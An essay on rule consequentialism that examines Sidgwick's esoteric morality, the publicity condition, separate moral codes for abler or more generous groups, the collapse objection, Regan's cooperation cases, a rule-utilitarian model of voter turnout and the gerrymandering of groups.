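A lifeguard's special duties come from her appointment rather than her strength as a swimmer. Some philosophers would instead tie the code to ability, so that people who reason better or care more about others would have different rules whether or not they had been given a special role. Utilitarians have discussed this idea since the nineteenth century, mostly in a version where the abler group keeps its rules secret.

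### Sidgwick's enlightened few

In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Henry Sidgwick considered exceptions to ordinary moral rules for people with exceptional "intellect, temperament, or character". He thought a community of enlightened utilitarians would accept such exceptions, but that announcing them in existing society might weaken everyone's attachment to the rules and do more harm than good. He concluded that it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

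Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), which also appeared in Polish as *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), defend Sidgwick with four examples:

- Asking people to give a tenth of their income to the poor may raise more money than asking for everything they can spare. If so, a consequentialist should recommend a tenth in public, give more, and privately advise an unusually generous friend to give more too.
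- An officer trains a select unit to break terrorists psychologically, and orders soldiers he trusts less to treat all prisoners humanely.
- A general secretly spares a deserter who has two small children, because more soldiers would desert if they heard of it.
- A surgeon kills a patient during a difficult operation and uses the organs to save four others. Nobody will ever suspect.

Only the first two examples depend on some people being more generous or more capable than others. The examples of the general and the surgeon depend mainly on secrecy.

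De Lazari-Radek and Singer stipulate that the surgeon's secret is perfectly safe, and they admit that the truth would probably come out if surgeons did this often. A rule consequentialist can't set that problem aside, because a code covers every occasion of the same kind. Suppose 100 surgeons each do this once, with a 1% chance of exposure each time. They save 300 more lives than they take, but the chance that at least one of them is exposed is about 63%. The secret rule does more harm than good if exposure would cause more than about 473 deaths by making people afraid of hospitals, which seems likely in a large country.

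### The publicity condition

The publicity condition requires a moral code to be fit to be known and taught openly to everyone. In Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, this includes being suitable for justifying your behaviour to others. Hooker associates the idea with Rawls, who traced it back to Kant.

One argument for the condition is about trust. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, asks how safe you would feel if you knew others felt free to attack, rob or lie to you whenever they convinced themselves it would do more good than harm. A secret code avoids this problem only until people suspect it exists.

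Singer's career shows how such suspicion arises. As Jenkins notes, Singer's early work asked people to give a great deal to the poor, but he later suggested 10% of income and then 1%. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan suspects that Singer still believes in the higher standard and conceals it to avoid alienating people. Caplan takes the paper on secrecy as strong confirmation. Singer stated the reasoning openly in 2002, when he wrote that we ought to advocate a less demanding morality if doing so has better results. But once someone has defended secrecy, readers can't easily tell whether they have changed their mind or only their public message.

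A second argument is about accountability. De Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine colonial administrators discussing how best to govern people they never consult. Such officials tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, and the people they govern can't criticize a policy they don't know about. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this as a strong reason for openness. They also mention the value of a shared code, the arrogance of elites, the public nature of moral education, and people's wish not to be deceived. They therefore agree with Hooker about most cases but disagree about whether there are exceptions.

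The argument from respect is that you should be able to justify your principles to each person face to face, which you can't do while deceiving them about what morality requires. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that they are justifying secret morality to their readers, and that anyone who practises it must be willing for others to do the same in similar circumstances. This rules out special pleading. But a second deserter, also a father, is in prison for life because too many people knew about his case, and the general still can't tell him why the first man went free.

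Eggleston (2013) argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* that even a weak form of the condition is too strict. This form rules out any theory that could ever require everybody to stop accepting it. A theory that requires people to avert disasters could require this, if the only way to avert a disaster would also make everyone abandon the theory. The weak form therefore excludes Hooker's theory and common-sense morality as well as act consequentialism. A theory could meet it only by requiring people to put the theory's continued acceptance above everything else, including people's lives.

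Eggleston is right about a condition that has to hold in every conceivable situation, but a weaker condition is enough for Hooker. He can compare codes on the assumption that people teach them openly, and admit that a bizarre emergency could justify concealment.

Eggleston also considers the republican idea of freedom, on which one group dominates another if it has power over them and nothing forces it to use that power in their interests. He replies that secret morality might sometimes serve common interests. That may be true, but nothing forces the group with the secret code to keep serving those interests, because nobody outside the group can object when it stops.

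### Wrongness and blame

In his 2010 reply, Hooker points out that act consequentialists judge everything by its results, including teaching, blaming and punishing. An act can therefore be right even though other people ought to blame and punish whoever did it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this. They think that if a justified breach of a good public rule comes to light, the public should in at least some cases react with hostility, because otherwise people will conclude that the rule no longer holds.

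Hooker developed the objection in 2016 into an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules.
2. Blame is appropriate only if an act is wrong, and it is usually appropriate if the act is wrong.
3. The best public rules determine which acts it is appropriate to blame.
4. So the same rules determine which acts are wrong.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer grant the first premise but not the second. They hold that an act is wrong if there is decisive reason not to do it. Hooker answers that you have decisive reason not to choose the flavour of sorbet you like less, yet choosing it isn't morally wrong.

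Act consequentialists say that we should blame ourselves when we have done wrong. Hooker thinks they can't consistently say this. He imagines being paralysed on his deathbed, unable to communicate, and realizing that he has usually failed to do the most good. Blaming himself would only make his last days more miserable, so act consequentialism implies that he shouldn't.

The dispute depends on what makes blame appropriate. If blame has to be deserved, the second premise is very plausible, and it is hard to see how a secret act could be right when everyone who discovered it ought to condemn it. If blame only has to be useful, the premise fails, and secret morality is at least consistent. Rule consequentialists have good reason to side with Hooker, since a close connection between wrongness and blame is part of the theory's appeal to them. But his argument doesn't count against separate codes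 that everyone knows about, because people could blame the members of each group for breaking that group's code.

### The genius and the archangel

An example from Margaret Little tests the single code more directly. In it, a world contains one genius and a million people who can follow only very simple rules, and the genius could do more good by following complicated ones. In *Ideal Code, Real World*, Hooker says the genius should follow the same simple rules as everyone else, unless that would lead to disaster.

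De Lazari-Radek and Singer use that exception against him. Suppose the country can defend itself only if its soldiers have internalized the rule "stay at your post unless ordered to retreat". Soldiers allowed to judge for themselves when disaster was coming would run at the first sign of danger. When the genius's platoon comes under attack, he correctly sees that resistance is futile and escapes. A television crew then asks why he left. If he answers honestly, other soldiers will start making exceptions too and the country will lose its defences. To prevent that disaster, he has to lie about the rule he followed.

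This shows that Hooker can't condemn all such deception, but not that he must accept a standing secret code, since telling one lie in an emergency is far from having a separate morality for an elite. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that Hooker counts even a single death as a possible disaster, so a government could invoke the exception often. A rule consequentialist should therefore want a narrower exception for officials, who face many such cases and have an interest in hiding their mistakes.

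Hooker later conceded that a single code for everyone is "less compelling" if people differ greatly in intelligence. He says rule utilitarians have been asking what morality requires of someone about as intelligent as most other people. This leaves open what morality requires of vastly more intelligent agents, which some AI systems might be.

R. M. Hare drew an even sharper contrast in *Moral Thinking* (1981). His "archangel" has superhuman knowledge, thinks with superhuman speed and clarity, and has no bias towards himself. He can work out the best act on each occasion, so he doesn't need simple rules. The "prole", named after the working class in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, knows very little, thinks very slowly and unclearly, and is extremely biased towards himself. He has to rely on simple principles learned from others.

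Hare thought that all of us resemble both figures to different degrees at different times. He didn't mean to divide humanity into two classes. A woman may think carefully about the ethics of inheritance on a quiet Sunday, and very badly a week later when she and her brother are dividing their mother's furniture. Hare advises people to examine their principles in calm moments and stick to them firmly the rest of the time. A single code could include that advice for everyone, so his distinction doesn't require two codes.

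Even a real archangel would have reason to keep most ordinary rules. If he broke promises whenever he correctly saw that doing so was best, people couldn't tell him from a clever fraud. Act consequentialists seem to agree. Their theory allows the best way of making decisions to vary with a person's abilities, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that in practice they mostly ignore such differences.

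### People who can't learn the code

A theory with a single code may still make allowances for lack of ability. Dale Miller's teaching version, for instance, excludes people with serious cognitive or motivational deficits from those who are to learn the code. Without some such exclusion, the code would have to be extremely simple for everyone to learn it. The well-being of those excluded still counts. The code can contain rules that protect a man with advanced dementia, for example, even though he can't learn it.

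Exempting people of low ability from the code doesn't by itself justify exempting people of high ability. There is no point in holding people to rules they can't understand, but a genius can follow the simple rules perfectly well, even if they could do better with different ones.

The boundary is not sharp, however. Someone with a moderate intellectual disability may understand "don't hit people" but not the exception for self-defence. Teaching that person only the simple rule amounts to giving them a simpler code, though this requires no deception. De Lazari-Radek and Singer raise a problem about how to judge such people. Suppose we teach a man never to lie because he would misjudge the exceptions, and he then refuses to lie to save an innocent person's life. He acted rightly by the rule we taught him but not by our own, and it would at the least be unfair to blame him.

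Motivational deficits need different treatment. A person who feels no guilt may understand the rules and obey them to avoid punishment. Rule consequentialists can reasonably leave such people out when estimating how well moral teaching will work, but these people's assaults are still wrong. Otherwise the code would exempt some of the people others most need protection from.

### An open code for moral elites

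Hooker rejects Sidgwick's proposal as "paternalistic duplicity", which he thinks would be wrong even if it did the most good. Jenkins replies that we dislike the idea of a code for elites because we expect it to be more permissive. But moral elites could be people with unusual empathy, generosity and skill in calculating consequences. Their code could be more demanding than everyone else's, and they could set a public example.

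Secrecy and permissiveness are separate features, and a code can have either without the other:

| | Secret | Openly known |
|---|---|---|
| **More freedom to break ordinary rules** | Sidgwick's exceptions for the few | Announced discretion for good reasoners |
| **Heavier duties** | Private advice to give more than a tenth | Jenkins's code for moral elites |

Making the codes public removes the duplicity and keeps the theory itself from being esoteric. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines a theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. When the codes are public, everyone can believe the same theory and see why it gives them different rules.

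Whether the paternalism also disappears depends on which abilities the elite have. Generous people can take on heavier duties without imposing anything on others. But a code for people who are skilled at calculating consequences would naturally give them more discretion, such as permission to break a confidence whenever that would do more good. This discretion is a power over other people, and making it public doesn't make it harmless. Jenkins's reply therefore works much better when the elite are unusually generous than when they are unusually good at calculating.

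Generous people may not need a separate code, though. Jenkins points out elsewhere that a rule to give "at least" a tenth leaves people free to give more. Suppose ten generous people each earn 50,000 a year and would give 18% under this rule, or 90,000 in total. A separate code requiring 20% would raise 100,000 if they all followed it, but it would also give people a reason to hide their generosity or not to develop it. If two of the ten passed themselves off as ordinary and gave 10%, the total would fall to 90,000.

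A separate code would also have strange effects on praise and blame. A generous woman who gave 15% would be doing wrong, while a selfish colleague on the same salary who gave 11% would be going beyond his duty. Jenkins finds it reasonable to give extra praise to people who find generosity difficult. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame even though she gave more than he did.

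### Deciding who is able

Any code for good reasoners requires a way to identify them, and people are poor judges of their own reasoning. Suppose that 100 people in every 1,000 are very good at spotting justified exceptions to a rule. Each justified exception does 10 units of good, and each mistaken one does 30 units of harm. The good reasoners are right 95% of the time, so their exceptions do 8 units of good on average (9.5 − 1.5). Everyone else is right 60% of the time, so their exceptions do 6 units of harm on average (12 − 6).

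| Who gets discretion | Good reasoners | Others | Result if each makes one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good reasoners | 100 | 0 | +800 |
| Anyone who claims to be one | 100 | 135 | −10 |
| Anyone who passes a fairly good test | 90 | 45 | +450 |

In the second row, all the good reasoners claim discretion, but so do 15% of the other 900 people, which wipes out the whole benefit even before counting any loss of trust. The test in the third row admits 90% of the good reasoners and 5% of the others. It preserves 450 of the 800 units of benefit, minus whatever it takes to run the test.

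The examiners shouldn't be people who expect to receive the discretion themselves, and they should include some of the people whom mistakes would harm. They should test for the kind of judgement the discretion requires, since someone who is good at weighing medical risks may be bad at deciding when to break a promise. People with discretion should have to record and later explain their exceptions, and should lose the discretion if they are often wrong. An exception that benefits the person making it should need someone else's approval in advance.

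Hardly any of these safeguards can work with a secret code. Outside examiners would have to know about the code, and a public record of exceptions would reveal it. The people who follow the code would have to choose one another and check one another's mistakes, much as Williams's colonial officials did.

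## Whether dividing the code leads back to act consequentialism

Good reasoners differ, since some are better at judging medical risks and others at judging when to break a promise. The case for giving them their own code therefore seems to support dividing them further, and Hooker fears that such division has no natural end. If every person, and then every situation, had a separate code, rule consequentialism might require each of us to do whatever is best on each occasion, which would make it act consequentialism. Critics first raised this kind of objection against theories with a single code.

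### Adding exceptions to one code

J. J. C. Smart in 1956 and David Lyons in 1965 argued that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. If stealing would do more good than not stealing on some occasion, people who followed the rule "don't steal, except on occasions like this" would do more good than people who followed the plain rule "don't steal". The same reasoning adds an exception for every other occasion on which breaking a rule has better results than keeping it. Once the code contains all these exceptions, it requires exactly the acts that act consequentialism requires.

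The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls excellent, is that people would abuse exceptions that allow stealing and trust one another less, just as they would with exceptions that allow breaking promises. Each exception also takes effort to teach.

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, thefts of a certain kind would do 50 units of good over a generation. Teaching everyone the exception that permits them would reduce the good by 0.1 units per person, or 100 in total. Since this loss is greater than the benefit, the exception stays out of the code even if nobody ever abuses it, and any abuse strengthens the case against it. These thefts are therefore wrong under rule consequentialism, although act consequentialism requires them.

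Someone who judges codes only by the results of compliance can't give this reply, because people who comply perfectly never misuse an exception. But Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, suggests that even this kind of theory can avoid collapsing into act consequentialism. Its rules might require the same acts as act consequentialism if everyone complied with them, but different acts in the actual world, where many people don't. For example, a rule that all the passengers should push a stalled bus requires you to push even if everyone else stays seated, when act consequentialism would have you save your strength.

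Critics used to add that a rule consequentialist who avoids collapse is incoherent, because she wants to do as much good as possible but keeps a rule even when breaking it would do more. Hooker can deny that she must have this aim, since he defends the theory by its fit with our moral convictions. Jenkins thinks Hooker has resolved the whole dilemma. A philosopher who wants separate codes purely for the extra good they would do is more vulnerable to the dilemma, and has to explain why we should pursue that extra good when choosing codes but not when choosing acts.

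### From groups to persons

Hooker's name for the endless division of codes is "runaway relativism". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a group differs from other people in a way that affects which rules would do the most good, it should have its own code.
2. The members of any group differ from one another in such ways too.
3. So each person should have a separate code.
4. Each person's circumstances also differ from one moment to the next.
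5. So each moment of a person's life should have a separate code, and the best code for a single moment says only "do the best act available".

The opening premise is too strong. A difference between people is a reason to divide the code only if the division does more good than harm. Suppose that a hospital's doctors share a code. Giving the surgeons a separate one would do 40 units of good by improving their conduct, and 15 units of harm through the extra work of teaching it and explaining the difference to patients and colleagues. Separating the heart surgeons from the other surgeons would do another 15 units of harm but only 12 of good, because the surgeons' code already contains most of what they need, so the heart surgeons don't get their own code.

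Dividing the code further also creates more potential for conflict. Two codes form one pair, but 100 codes form 4,950, and any pair could lead to disputes like the one between the doctor and the patient over the frightening diagnosis.

Kahn holds that the relative view has principled reasons not to give each person a separate code. One is his appeal to costless benefits, which doesn't support a division that benefits nobody or leaves somebody worse off. The moderate thesis still allows a code for one person. For example, the only doctor on a remote island might need different rules about treating friends and relatives, since she can't send them to a colleague. But the islanders could also regard this as the code for a role that happens to have one holder, and teach it to her successor.

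On this answer, how far the code should be divided depends on facts about teaching and conflict. If teaching became much easier, as it may for machines, the best arrangement could contain many more codes. People who share Hooker's conviction that morality is a shared code will want a fixed limit on division, which the relative view doesn't have. But consequentialists have little reason to object, since the code would be divided further only when doing so does good.

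### From persons to moments

Kahn also asks why the argument should stop at persons rather than go on to persons at particular moments. He doesn't see this as a problem, because he thinks the argument has already failed by then. The question is still worth answering, since the argument reaches act consequentialism only with the step to particular moments.

The best answer is that a separate code for each moment would destroy most of the value of having codes. Internalizing a rule takes time, and nobody can develop a conscience about a rule that will apply to them only this afternoon. People also need to rely on what someone will do later. If you borrow money on Monday and promise to repay it on Friday, the lender wants to know that the rule about promises will still bind you on Friday.

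The code can be divided somewhat more finely than by person, though. A conscript could reasonably have a soldier's code for two years and then give it up, as long as the duties that should outlast the service continue. The same reasoning rules out a code that lasts only two minutes.

Even a code that applied for only two minutes wouldn't always amount to act consequentialism. If a rule could enter your conscience instantly and disappear just as fast, its value would still include any reassurance or alarm that other people felt on learning that you had it. The final step of the argument works only if learning a rule takes no effort and having it affects nothing except the act you do.

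### One person, one code

Giving each person their own best code leads to individual rule consequentialism, which still differs from act consequentialism. Suppose that Ann has ten opportunities a year to tell a client a convenient lie. On four of them, she has good evidence that the lie would do 5 units of good. On the other six, the lie would do 10 units of harm each time, but if Ann allowed herself any lies, she would talk herself into these as well. A code that permits beneficial lies would therefore produce 20 units of good and 60 of harm. The best code for her forbids all ten lies, so individual rule consequentialism forbids even the four that act consequentialism requires.

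Lyons called two principles "extensionally equivalent" if they always give the same judgments about particular acts. Jenkins finds this too coarse for comparing moral theories and distinguishes three relations:

- **Behavioural equivalence:** a person who successfully follows one theory does all the same things as a person who successfully follows the other.
- **Rightness equivalence:** the theories agree about which acts are right and which are wrong.
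- **Praise equivalence:** the theories agree about when people deserve praise or blame.

Two theories have the same content only if all three relations hold. Jenkins credits Kahn with showing that individual rule consequentialism doesn't collapse into ordinary act consequentialism. Jenkins then compares individual rule consequentialism with two theories it resembles more closely.

Peter Railton's sophisticated consequentialism is a form of act consequentialism on which people should cultivate the dispositions that will let them do the most good over their lives. Ann would cultivate strict honesty and refuse to tell any of the ten lies, as she would under individual rule consequentialism. But under sophisticated consequentialism an act is still wrong if another act would have done more good, so Ann acts wrongly four times a year, though blamelessly. Under individual rule consequentialism,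 she acts rightly every time and deserves praise for it. Jenkins finds it somewhat bizarre that even a scrupulous follower of Railton's theory must admit to acting wrongly so often.

The difference in praise is smaller than it sounds, because neither theory blames Ann. Her life would also be the same under both. Individual rule consequentialism avoids collapse because it disagrees with act consequentialism about which acts are right, but it doesn't guide people differently from a sensible act consequentialism.

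The other comparison is with Robert Adams's motive utilitarianism, on which a morally perfect person has the most useful pattern of motivation that is causally possible for human beings. Jenkins points out that Adams does not count the burden of acquiring these motives. Counting it can change the ranking, as with Codes A and B. Adams's theory favours the motives that do the most good once people have them, while individual rule consequentialism may favour motives that do slightly less good but are much easier to acquire.

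Jenkins suggests that Adams could bring the theories together by including second-order motives, such as a meat-eater's desire to become someone who doesn't want meat. Acting on such a desire takes effort, and Jenkins suspects that once that effort is counted, both theories would recommend the same motives and behaviour. The theories might still differ in content, because Adams's theory is about which motives to have and doesn't determine which acts are right.

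### Sixty villagers and a well

Choosing each person's code separately can miss benefits that arise only when people change together, as in the example of the factories on the river. This is a more serious problem for individual rule consequentialism than its resemblance to these theories.

A village of 100 people has a well that will run dry unless at least 60 of them stop drawing from it for a season. Saving the well is worth 200 units to the village, and each person who stops loses 1 unit.

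| Villagers who refrain | Value of saving the well | Total sacrifice | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| 60 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A shared code could name 60 villagers who must refrain, or pick them out by a condition such as living nearest the river. If they comply, the village gains 140 units.

If the other 99 villagers all draw, a villager who internalizes "refrain" loses 1 unit and the well still runs dry, so the best individual code for that villager permits drawing. The same is true of every villager. When all of them draw, each has the best individual code and nobody does wrong, but the village gets nothing.

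The theory also allows the better result. If exactly 60 people refrain, the well depends on each of them, so the best code for each still requires refraining. The other 40 would only waste a unit by joining in. The outcome worth 140 and the outcome worth 0 therefore both satisfy individual rule consequentialism, and no villager acting alone can improve on the outcome worth 0.

Uncertainty about what the others will do can give a villager reason to refrain. Refraining sacrifices 1 unit and saves 200 if exactly 59 others refrain, so a villager should refrain if the chance of that is more than 1 in 200. If each of the others has a 60% chance of refraining, the chance that exactly 59 do is about 8%, so refraining is worth it. If each has a 40% chance, it is roughly 1 in 27,000, so refraining isn't worth it. Individual codes can therefore sustain cooperation that people already expect, but they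 can't start it where people expect none.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows that act consequentialism has the same weakness. In his main example, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button and can't influence each other's choice. The total good depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

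If both push, each has done the best act available given what the other did. But that is also true if neither pushes, because pushing alone would have reduced the value of the outcome from 6 to 0. Both people therefore satisfy act consequentialism in either case. Regan doesn't deny that both should push, which may seem obvious, but he points out that act consequentialism isn't what makes it obvious. He argues that whenever a group produces the best results it can, all its members satisfy act consequentialism, but that they can all satisfy it without producing those results.

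According to Regan, Peter Singer and others have suggested a remedy that gives each participant a share of the credit. Each of the 60 villagers who save the well would get credit for a sixtieth of 200, or about 3.3 units, which is more than the 1 unit of sacrifice. Regan rejects this remedy using two cases that also involve 100 people, at least 60 of whom must take part for the project to succeed. In the first, 99 people are already taking part in a project worth 110 units. The last person, Jones, would get credit for 1.1 units by joining and could do 1 unit of good elsewhere, so he joins even though the project already has enough people. In the second, 59 people are taking part in a project worth 50 units. Jones would get credit for only 0.83 units by joining, so he does his 1 unit of good elsewhere and the 50 units are lost.

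In the village, sharing the credit would lead all 100 people to refrain once 59 of them did, for a net gain of 100 rather than 140. Sharing the credit wouldn't help if nobody refrained, because there would be no credit to share.

### Doing your part

A shared code can avoid the bad outcome by telling each person what to do. Regan examines the purest version of this, a list that tells every agent by name to do their part in the best plan for all, whatever the others do. If everyone complies, this guarantees the best result. But if Poof ignores the list, Whiff must still push, and the result is 0 instead of 6. If only 30 of the 60 named villagers comply, they lose 30 units for nothing.

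Telling both agents to "push if the other pushes, and otherwise don't" doesn't solve the problem, because this is just act consequentialism again, and both can obey it by not pushing. A more careful code gives that instruction to Whiff and tells Poof to push regardless, so they can both obey only by pushing. But a code telling both to push regardless does equally well under full compliance, even though the two codes give Whiff opposite instructions if Poof doesn't push. A test that considers only full compliance therefore gives no basis for choosing between them. This is a strong objection to the older compliance versions of rule consequentialism, but Hooker's version, which assumes 90% acceptance, is less exposed to it.

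Under Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each agent identifies the people who are willing and able to cooperate, and then does his or her own part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else will behave. If 70 villagers are willing, they choose 60 among themselves to refrain. If only 40 are willing, the best plan is for all of them to keep drawing, which avoids a pointless loss of 40 units. Regan argues that no theory of the form "do the act which ..." can guarantee that its followers always do the best they can together, however many of them there are. His theory can guarantee this because it also requires a decision procedure. His definition of success excludes the effects of using this procedure, although he argues that including them would damage his case only slightly. A rule consequentialist who counts the burden of teaching a code would have to count the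 burden of the procedure too.

This suggests that the "runaway relativism" objection conflates how many codes there are with whether we choose them jointly. Suppose each of the 100 villagers had a personal code, and 60 of the codes said "refrain" and 40 said "draw". The code would be divided about as finely as possible, but the village would still gain 140 units, minus any loss from extra teaching. Jenkins's formulation would allow this because it ranks whole arrangements. So a defender of separate codes can accept very fine divisions without leaving the village at 0.

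Woodard thinks that rule consequentialism, at least in its compliance versions, is best understood as claiming that you can have a reason to do something because it is part of a good pattern of action. A group could carry out the pattern, or a single person could carry it out over time. Ann's honesty is a personal pattern, so individual rule consequentialism can require her to refuse even the beneficial lies. Saving the well is a group pattern, and her individual code leaves it out unless enough other people are already doing their part. But Woodard doesn't think that such reasons should always outweigh others. A villager has little reason to give up water if she knows that nobody else will.

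### Voters who follow a rule for their side

Elections resemble the well, because a side needs enough votes but a single vote rarely decides the result. Someone looking for their own best code may still have a reason to vote. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) find in *Voting as a Rational Choice* that for voters who care about other people, the expected value of voting is roughly the same whatever the size of the electorate. In an electorate ten times as large, a vote may be a tenth as likely to decide the result, but the result affects ten times as many people.

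Economists have also modelled voters who think about what their whole side should do. In John Harsanyi's 1980 model, a policy that is good for everyone needs a fixed number of votes to pass. The policy fails if nobody votes, but much of the effort is wasted if everybody does, so the best rule has each person vote with a probability between 0 and 1. *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* (Coate and Conlin 2004) applies a similar idea to two competing sides. Each voter follows the rule that would be best for their own side if everyone on that side followed it.

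In an earlier version, *Voter Turnout* (Coate and Conlin 2002), each supporter of a measure gains b if it passes and each opponent loses x. Each person's burden of voting is equally likely to be any value between 0 and c. Supporters vote if their burden is at most s, and opponents vote if theirs is at most o. A fraction s/c of supporters therefore votes, and those who vote bear an average burden of s/2, so the average across all supporters is s²/(2c).

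If supporters are a fraction μ of the population, the measure passes when μs is greater than (1 − μ)o. Nobody knows μ in advance, but everyone knows its probability distribution, a beta distribution with parameters ν and ω. Let P be the resulting probability that the measure passes. Supporters choose s to maximize Pb − s²/2c, taking o as given, and opponents choose o to maximize −Px − o²/2c, taking s as given. If there is a solution in which some but not all members of each side vote, it is:

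s² = c · x^(ν/2) · b^(ω/2 + 1) / [(√x + √b)^(ν + ω) · B(ν, ω)]

o² = c · x^(ν/2 + 1) · b^(ω/2) / [(√x + √b)^(ν + ω) · B(ν, ω)]

Here B(ν, ω) is the constant that makes the probabilities for μ add up to 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives s/o = √(b/x). So if one side's members care four times as much about the result as the other's, they vote at twice the rate.

Coate and Conlin tested the model on 363 Texas referenda, held between 1976 and 1996, on whether to relax complete local bans on selling alcohol. These referenda suited the test because they were usually held separately from other elections, so people had no other reason to vote that day. Turnout averaged 36% of the voting-age population and varied widely. The estimates allowed for factors such as the share of Baptists in the county, the kind of sales proposed and whether the vote fell on a weekend. The estimates imply average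 turnout of 31% among supporters and 42% among opponents, who cared more about the result.

The model explained 54% of the variation in turnout for the measures and 49% of the variation in turnout against them. It fitted significantly better than two simpler models, one in which people are more likely to vote the more strongly they feel, and one in which they are more likely to vote the more neighbours they expect to agree with them. The log-likelihoods were 749, 704 and 692 respectively (higher is better). A model in which voters weigh only the effect of their own vote did less well on Texas liquor referenda. Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008), in *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections*, found that it predicted turnout fairly well but predicted closer results than occurred, and that a simple model of voting as self-expression outperformed it.

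A good fit doesn't show that voters reason this way. The 2002 version acknowledges that the data can't distinguish people who follow the best rule for their side from sides that collectively decide which of their members should vote. But the results show that a rule for a group can explain behaviour that is hard to explain by looking at each vote separately.

These voters aren't rule consequentialists in Hooker's sense, because they count only their own side's good, so the problem of the well arises again between groups. Suppose that b and x are both 1, ν and ω are both 2, and c is 2. The equations give turnout of 43% on each side and an average burden of about 0.19 units per person. If both sides halved their thresholds, the burden would fall to about 0.05, and the measure would be just as likely to pass, because P depends only on the ratio of s to o. But neither side will halve its threshold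 alone, because that would make it more likely to lose.

The waste in Texas seems to have been large. Coate and Conlin estimate that 110 of the 363 proposed changes would have done residents more good than harm, but that only 39 of the referenda were worth holding once the burden of voting was included. A rule consequentialist who counted everyone's good would choose the two sides' rules together and have both sides vote less, but not so little that a few voters could decide the result by chance.

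## Which groups may have a code of their own

Everyone belongs to countless groups. You may be a parent, a person taller than your doctor, and someone who would do more good this afternoon by breaking a promise than by keeping it. If any such group can have its own code, a defender of separate codes can reach almost any verdict by choosing which of the agent's groups to use. This is the gerrymandering objection, named after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that a chosen party wins.

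### An exception that returns as a group

Suppose the ideal code leaves out the exception "unless breaking the promise would do more good" because people would misuse it. A defender of separate codes could instead propose a new group, made up of people who would do more good by breaking their promises. Their code would permit them to do so, and everyone else would keep the rule without the exception.

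Suppose people in a town make 1,000 promises a year, each by a different person. Breaking five of them would do 10 units of good each, even after counting the disappointment caused, so a separate code that lets those five people break their promises gains 50 units. But suppose people learn about this code. Anyone who receives a promise then has to allow for the chance that the promisor is one of the exceptions. If this makes each promise worth 0.1 units less, the loss is 100 units, and the town is 50 units worse off than if everyone had to keep their promises. Because the loss applies to all 1,000 promises, even a loss of 0.05 units per promise would cancel the gain.

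The special code is also hard to teach to the right people. Nobody knows in March which promises will be worth breaking in October, so a teacher can't teach it to only the five promisors. All 1,000 would have to learn the code and a test for whether they belonged to the group, and some would misapply the test. If each mistaken breach does 8 units of harm, seven people who wrongly place themselves in the group cancel the gain, even if nobody trusts promises any less.

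A useful way to test any proposed group is to rewrite its code as an exception in the shared code. If the exception would do more harm than good, a defender of the group has to explain what difference a separate code makes. It changes only the wording for the five promisors, but it can change a good deal for doctors, because medical schools can teach them rules that nobody else has to learn.

### Everyone keeps promises except John

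A similar problem arises for Woodard's idea of reasons that come from good patterns of action. In *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, Woodard (2019) describes a shopper who is about to buy the last gadget in stock, then remembers that children made it in dangerous conditions. Refusing would achieve nothing, because the next person in the queue will buy it, but the shopper may still want no part in it.

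Woodard counts any combination of acts as a pattern, including "I mow the lawn, you eat a gherkin". Only "eligible" patterns give people reasons to act. A pattern is eligible only if people could carry it out and there is some chance that the others will do their part. Woodard accepted the second condition because of an argument by Alexander Dietz. Suppose war and disease will end if Wendy and Hans both press a button, but an innocent person will die for nothing if only one of them does. Hans refuses to press. Without the second condition, the enormous value of pressing together could give Wendy a decisive reason to press alone.

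These two conditions don't prevent gerrymandering. Suppose John could do slightly more good by breaking a promise than by keeping it. "Everyone keeps their promises" is a good pattern, but "everyone else keeps their promises and John breaks his" is slightly better. It also meets both conditions, because John can do his part in it and the others are willing to do theirs. There is a similar pattern whenever breaking a promise would do more good, so reasons based on patterns would never count against the act with the best consequences. They could still help people coordinate, but they couldn't explain why John should keep his promise.

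Woodard considers counting only patterns that are practices, or established activities. This would include promise-keeping and exclude promise-keeping by everyone except John. Woodard finds the restriction promising but too narrow, because people can also have reason to start a new practice. It also lacks a rationale beyond avoiding the unwanted result, and Woodard leaves open a full account of which patterns are eligible. Using the restriction to choose which groups get their own code has another drawback, because castes are established too.

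Even with practices, we have some freedom in deciding who belongs to the group. In a case from Bernard Williams, Jim must either shoot one innocent person or let Pedro shoot that person and nineteen others. Pedro won't cooperate, so the pattern in which neither man shoots isn't eligible. Woodard suggests that Jim's reason not to shoot could come from a different pattern, in which people who respect rights don't violate them. Pedro isn't part of that pattern, so his refusal no longer matters. This may well be the right group for Jim, but we need an independent reason to think so, since we could also reach a worse conclusion by leaving out uncooperative people.

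### Letting consequences choose the groups

One answer to the gerrymandering objection is to select both the groups and their codes by their consequences, as Jenkins's formulation does. The consequentialist justification is that any other limit on groups could exclude an arrangement that would make people better off. This approach also correctly rejects the separate code in the promise example, because that code does 50 units more harm than good.

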